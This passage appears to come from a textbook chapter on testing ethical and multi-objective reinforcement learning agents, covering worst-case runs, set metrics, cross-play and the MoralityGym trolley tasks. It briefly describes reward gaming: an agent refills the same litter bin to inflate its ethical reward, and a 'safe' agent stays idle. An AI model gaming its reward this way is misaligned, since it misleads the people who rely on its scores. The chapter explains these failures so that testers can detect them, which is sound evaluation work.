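3. Count each kind of harm separately in every run, and examine the worst runs as well as the average.
4. Repeat the test with other weights, other partners and other surroundings.

### The worst runs

Suppose one delivery robot hits one person in every tenth run, and another hits ten people in every hundredth run. Both average 0.1 collisions per run, but the second occasionally causes a disaster. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested whether training methods differ in how violations are spread across runs. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights creatures, and added three rules against killing harmless animals, cutting more than a set amount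 of wood per run, and killing hostile creatures that are still far away.

The study compared four training methods: a fixed penalty for violations, a weighted sum with a range of weights, a Lagrange multiplier that keeps the average number of violations under a limit, and a utility function applied to each run (ESR). Under ESR, the game score counts for almost nothing once a run exceeds its allowance of violations. The study used 183 training runs, with three random seeds and about 2,400 test runs per setting.

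The four methods performed similarly on average. With any of them, an agent that almost never killed an animal scored about 16% less than an agent with no rule. Their worst runs differed, as these results for the rule against killing animals show.

| Training | Game score | Killings per 1,000 steps | Runs with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
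| ESR, one killing allowed per run | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier, average limit 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

Singh and colleagues think the comparison with the weighted sum favours the weighted sum, because that agent had the higher game score. But it also killed nearly twice as often on average, so some of its bad runs reflect a different trade-off. Comparing ESR with the Lagrange multiplier is fairer, and the gap between them is small. It is wider for the wood rule, where the worst tenth of runs averaged 1.14 violations with ESR and 3.73 with the multiplier. However, the ESR agent used little of its allowance in that task, so it probably broke the rule less on average too. One training run also collapsed.

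The ESR agent also killed an animal in about half of its runs (48% in one table, 56% in another). This was within its allowance, but an owner who wants no killing needs the strict version, which almost never killed and scored 30.9.

Two details of the study are useful for any test. Singh and colleagues counted the deaths themselves because the game's achievement record includes only the first kill of each type of creature in a run. Even the agent without ethical training almost never killed distant creatures, so sparing them is not evidence of ethical training.

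### Scores for a set of policies

If the designer has trained several policies for people to choose from, the test should cover the whole set. Researchers mostly use two measures. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that lie above a chosen reference point and that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. Expected utility takes the best score the set offers each likely user and averages it over users:

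EU = E[max over policies in the set of u(V)]

Ana and Ben's irrigation system shows how the two can disagree. In the next table, all the users in the fourth column use weighted sums, with every weight equally likely, while half of those in the last column use maximin instead. No user accepts a random policy.

| Set of policies | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility, weighted sums | Expected utility, half maximin |
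|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 21 | 300 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| (4, 4) | 25 | 196 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 37 | 316 | 7.5 | 5.75 |

With the reference point at (−1, −1), the equal division covers an area of 5 × 5 = 25. The other two policies cover 11 each and overlap by 1, so together they cover 21. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) reverses the order of the first two sets, although no policy has changed.

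Hypervolume is still popular because, as *LEMUR* (2026) explains, it is the only common measure that always scores a set higher than any set it dominates. Its main weakness, according to *PRISM* (2026), is that it has no direct link to what users value. Expected utility has that link, but *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends it when the designer has a good idea of users' likely utility functions. A designer who wrongly assumed that everybody uses a weighted sum would conclude that the equal division adds nothing.

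A third measure, sparsity, averages the squared gaps between neighbouring policies. A low value is meant to show that the set offers a fine-grained choice of policies, but *LEMUR* warns that a set collapsed to a single policy also has low sparsity. None of these measures would have revealed the bad runs in Craftax, because they use each policy's average returns. Adding the ESR agents to the Craftax set raised hypervolume by only 6%.

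### Whether the weights have any effect

Expected utility also assumes that each user gets the best policy in the set for them, but a single network that takes the weights as input may not provide it. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) compared such a network with two agents that ignore the weights. In two of three video games, one of those two agents had both the highest hypervolume and the highest expected utility because it was better at the games.

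As a more direct test, they propose running the agent with many different weights and calculating the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A value near 1 means that raising the weight reliably raises the return. In Tetris, the three correlations were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.70. In Snake, they were 0.96 for avoiding death, −0.16 for eating food and −0.66 for eating the remains of other snakes. A user who raised the weight on eating remains would therefore tend to get less of that behaviour.

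A correlation below 1 isn't always a sign of a faulty agent. The best irrigation policy switches abruptly when Ana's weight passes one half, so even a perfect agent would score only about 0.87. The tester should plot the returns against the weights before rejecting the agent.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, traced one way that an agent stops responding to the trade-off a user requests. To reuse data, some algorithms relabel past experience as if the user had requested whatever trade-off the agent achieved. If a hopping robot is told to balance speed against energy use but falls over after a brief shuffle, training treats the shuffle's trade-off as the one requested. After many such runs, the robot behaves in much the same way whatever the user asks for.

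Relabelling harmed 19 of the 36 tested combinations of algorithm and environment and improved one. Damage here means the share of weight settings at which the agent achieved less than 90% of the utility it had without relabelling. Mixing 25% of the achieved trade-off with 75% of the requested one cut that share from 69% to 6%.

Bonin and colleagues also found a fault in the standard relabelling method, which replaces negative returns with zero before converting them into weights. An objective made up only of penalties, such as one for energy use, therefore gets no weight in the relabelled data. A tester can look for faults like this by putting all the weight on such an objective and checking that the penalty shrinks.

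### Measures for several agents

When several agents act together, the tester should start with their total return and how equally they share it. For n agents with non-negative returns R₁, …, Rₙ, a common measure of equality is

1 − Σᵢⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n × total return)

The sum counts each pair twice, and the result is 1 when all returns are equal. The tester should calculate this result for each run and then average the results, because returns that are equal on average can be very unequal within each run.

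Another useful measure is how much an agent could gain by deviating alone. These are the measures for one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Behaviour | Total return | Equality | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Mutual defection is perfectly equal and no agent can gain by deviating from it, but it is the worst outcome overall. A large gain from deviating is mostly a problem when the agents have different owners, since an owner could then gain by replacing its agent. In a large environment, the tester can estimate the gain by training a challenger, as Littman did, but the true gain may be larger because a better challenger might exist.

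### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can develop habits that other agents don't understand. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual check for this in cooperative games. Researchers train several teams with the same program but different random seeds, then swap their members. The original teams' average score minus the mixed teams' average score measures how much the agents rely on private habits.

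Agents can score much lower with partners they did not train with. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Overcooked V2, a game in which players prepare meals together. In one kitchen, ordinary agents scored 195 with the partners they had trained with and 40 with partners from another training run. Chirra and colleagues also asked language models to write a policy as a program and improve it by testing it with copies of itself. In the same kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 213 with their own partners and 211 with partners from separate attempts. Such programs had the best scores with partners from separate attempts in all six kitchens, but some still scored much lower with them than with their own partners. In another kitchen, Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 to 120.

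Chirra and colleagues call success with other seeds necessary but not sufficient. Wolski and colleagues asked whether it at least predicts success with partners programmed by another team. They trained 22 versions of one algorithm, changing details such as the network and the learning rate, and kept the 11 that played well with their own partners. Mixed teams averaged 4.89 when both members came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different ones. The similar scores support testing with other seeds, but only for one algorithm in one game, with partners that all use the same general method.

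Partners with different goals are a harder test. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger language models always cooperated with copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, but defected when paired with a smaller model that defected. That response may be sensible, but testing the models only with copies of themselves would not have shown the owner that they could defect.

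Designers can test behaviour under mixed motives with *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games in which the agents under test meet unfamiliar agents, usually alongside some they know. More than 600 people took part in a 2023 competition based on it, and *Melting Pot Contest* reports that several entries beat the established baselines. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the same idea to language-model agents that interact in ordinary language. A designer without such a collection can still test an agent with one partner that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that responds to what the agent does.

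### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers 98 test tasks based on the trolley problem. An agent on a small grid must reach a goal while trolleys run towards humans, animals or robots. It can push characters, or divert the trolleys by pulling levers, and in some tasks it can save others by sacrificing itself.

A ranked list of norms, which they call a morality chain, determines the moral score. Each norm gives the policy a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher weight is

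(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference that should matter, for example 0.01. With two norms the weights are 200 and 1, and a third norm at the top would have a weight of 20,200. An improvement of β on one norm then outweighs any loss on all the norms below it, so the score closely imitates a lexicographic order.

In one task, the trolley kills five people if the agent does nothing and three if it pulls the lever. If the agent pushes a bystander onto the track, the bystander dies but the five are saved. The formula gives these policies the following scores.

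| Policy | Deaths | Score if "don't push" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When "don't push" ranks first, saving two people raises the score by only 0.002, so a policy that lets everybody die gets a nearly perfect score. The weights put the policies in the intended order, but the size of the score is a poor measure of how much harm occurs. Testers should read the separate score for each norm, which the software also reports.

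Rosen and colleagues tested four trained agents and a policy that moves at random. Three of the trained agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. One was trained on the task reward alone, one with a penalty for moral violations, and one with a Lagrange multiplier. The fourth used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep each update within a limit on violations. The paper reports 14 scores for each agent, covering four morality chains and several types of task.

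| Agent | Average of the 14 scores | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a penalty | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.996 |
| CPO | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| PPO on the task alone | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The random policy beat the agent with the multiplier in 13 of the 14 comparisons. Rosen and colleagues conclude that existing methods for safe reinforcement learning often fail on these problems. This may underrate the multiplier method, which used mostly default settings and might do better with tuning. In four comparisons, it scored exactly the same as the agent trained on the task alone, which suggests that the multiplier had little effect there.

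The simple penalty did best, but the agent was trained to avoid the same violations that the test counts, in the same environments. The result shows that the agent could optimise a given ranking of norms, but not that it could work out which norms apply. Rosen and colleagues also acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent dilemmas in which two duties are equally strong.

### How few tests researchers share

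A common set of tasks is useful because research teams have mostly tested their methods on their own problems. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work published before January 4, 2024, and found very few settings that different teams shared. Most studies compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethical training, so they don't show which ethical method is better.

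The review gives the number of papers it covers as 62 in its introduction but 48 in its methods section. The figure of 48 is probably closer, since the review's tables cite about 50 different papers.

Only one family of tests had caught on. In these tests, which include the ethical gathering game, agents share scarce resources and are judged on whether the community can support everyone. All the papers that used the public civility game came from one team, and two others used a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is wrong. Vishwanath and colleagues also doubt that some tests involve ethics at all. In several, an agent only had to avoid forbidden squares on a grid, and in one, a robot learned to cook meals its owner would like.

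### Signs of common failures

- **The agent behaves the same at every weight.** Try each objective at its highest and lowest weight. If the returns hardly change, the network may be ignoring its input, or one policy may really be best at all weights. Training a separate agent at an extreme weight can distinguish the two.
- **An objective improves only on paper.** Refilling the same bin in the civility game, for example, would raise the ethical reward without removing any more litter. Count the outcome with a measure that played no part in training, and watch some complete runs.
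- **A safety score is perfect but the agent does nothing useful.** A car that never leaves the depot never crashes. Check the task return in the same runs as the safety score.
- **Cooperation collapses with a new partner.** Compare the agent's own return with the total. If both fall with a cooperative stranger, the agent probably relies on private habits. If only its own return falls with a selfish partner, that partner is probably exploiting it.
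- **Results vary widely between seeds.** In Overcooked, *PopGen* (2026) reports that ordinary self-play averaged 134 with training partners and 63 with new ones, but the standard deviations over five runs were 151 and 65. Test the particular policy that will be deployed, because another policy from the same program may behave differently.

### From a small world to deployment

An agent that passes a test in a small simulated world can meet the stated limits under the tested conditions. Passing is also fair evidence that the objectives are compatible there and that the training method can find a policy that satisfies them. A failure is often more informative, because a method that can't train an agent to follow a simple rule with perfect information is unlikely to do so on a real street.

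A simulated agent usually has information that a real one lacks. In MoralityGym, it receives each character's exact position and a label showing whether the character is human. A real robot has to recognise people from camera images, and it may encounter harms that nobody included in the test.

Showing that a harm is rare takes many test runs. If an agent completes n independent runs without a violation, we can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below about 3/n. For 2,400 clean runs, this limit is one violation in 800 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and the result would still apply only to conditions like those in the test.

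At a rate of one violation in 800 deliveries, a company with 1,000 robots that each make ten deliveries a day would have about twelve violations daily. It would be safer to start with a few robots in one district, keep counting the same harms as in the test, and decide in advance how many violations will stop the trial.
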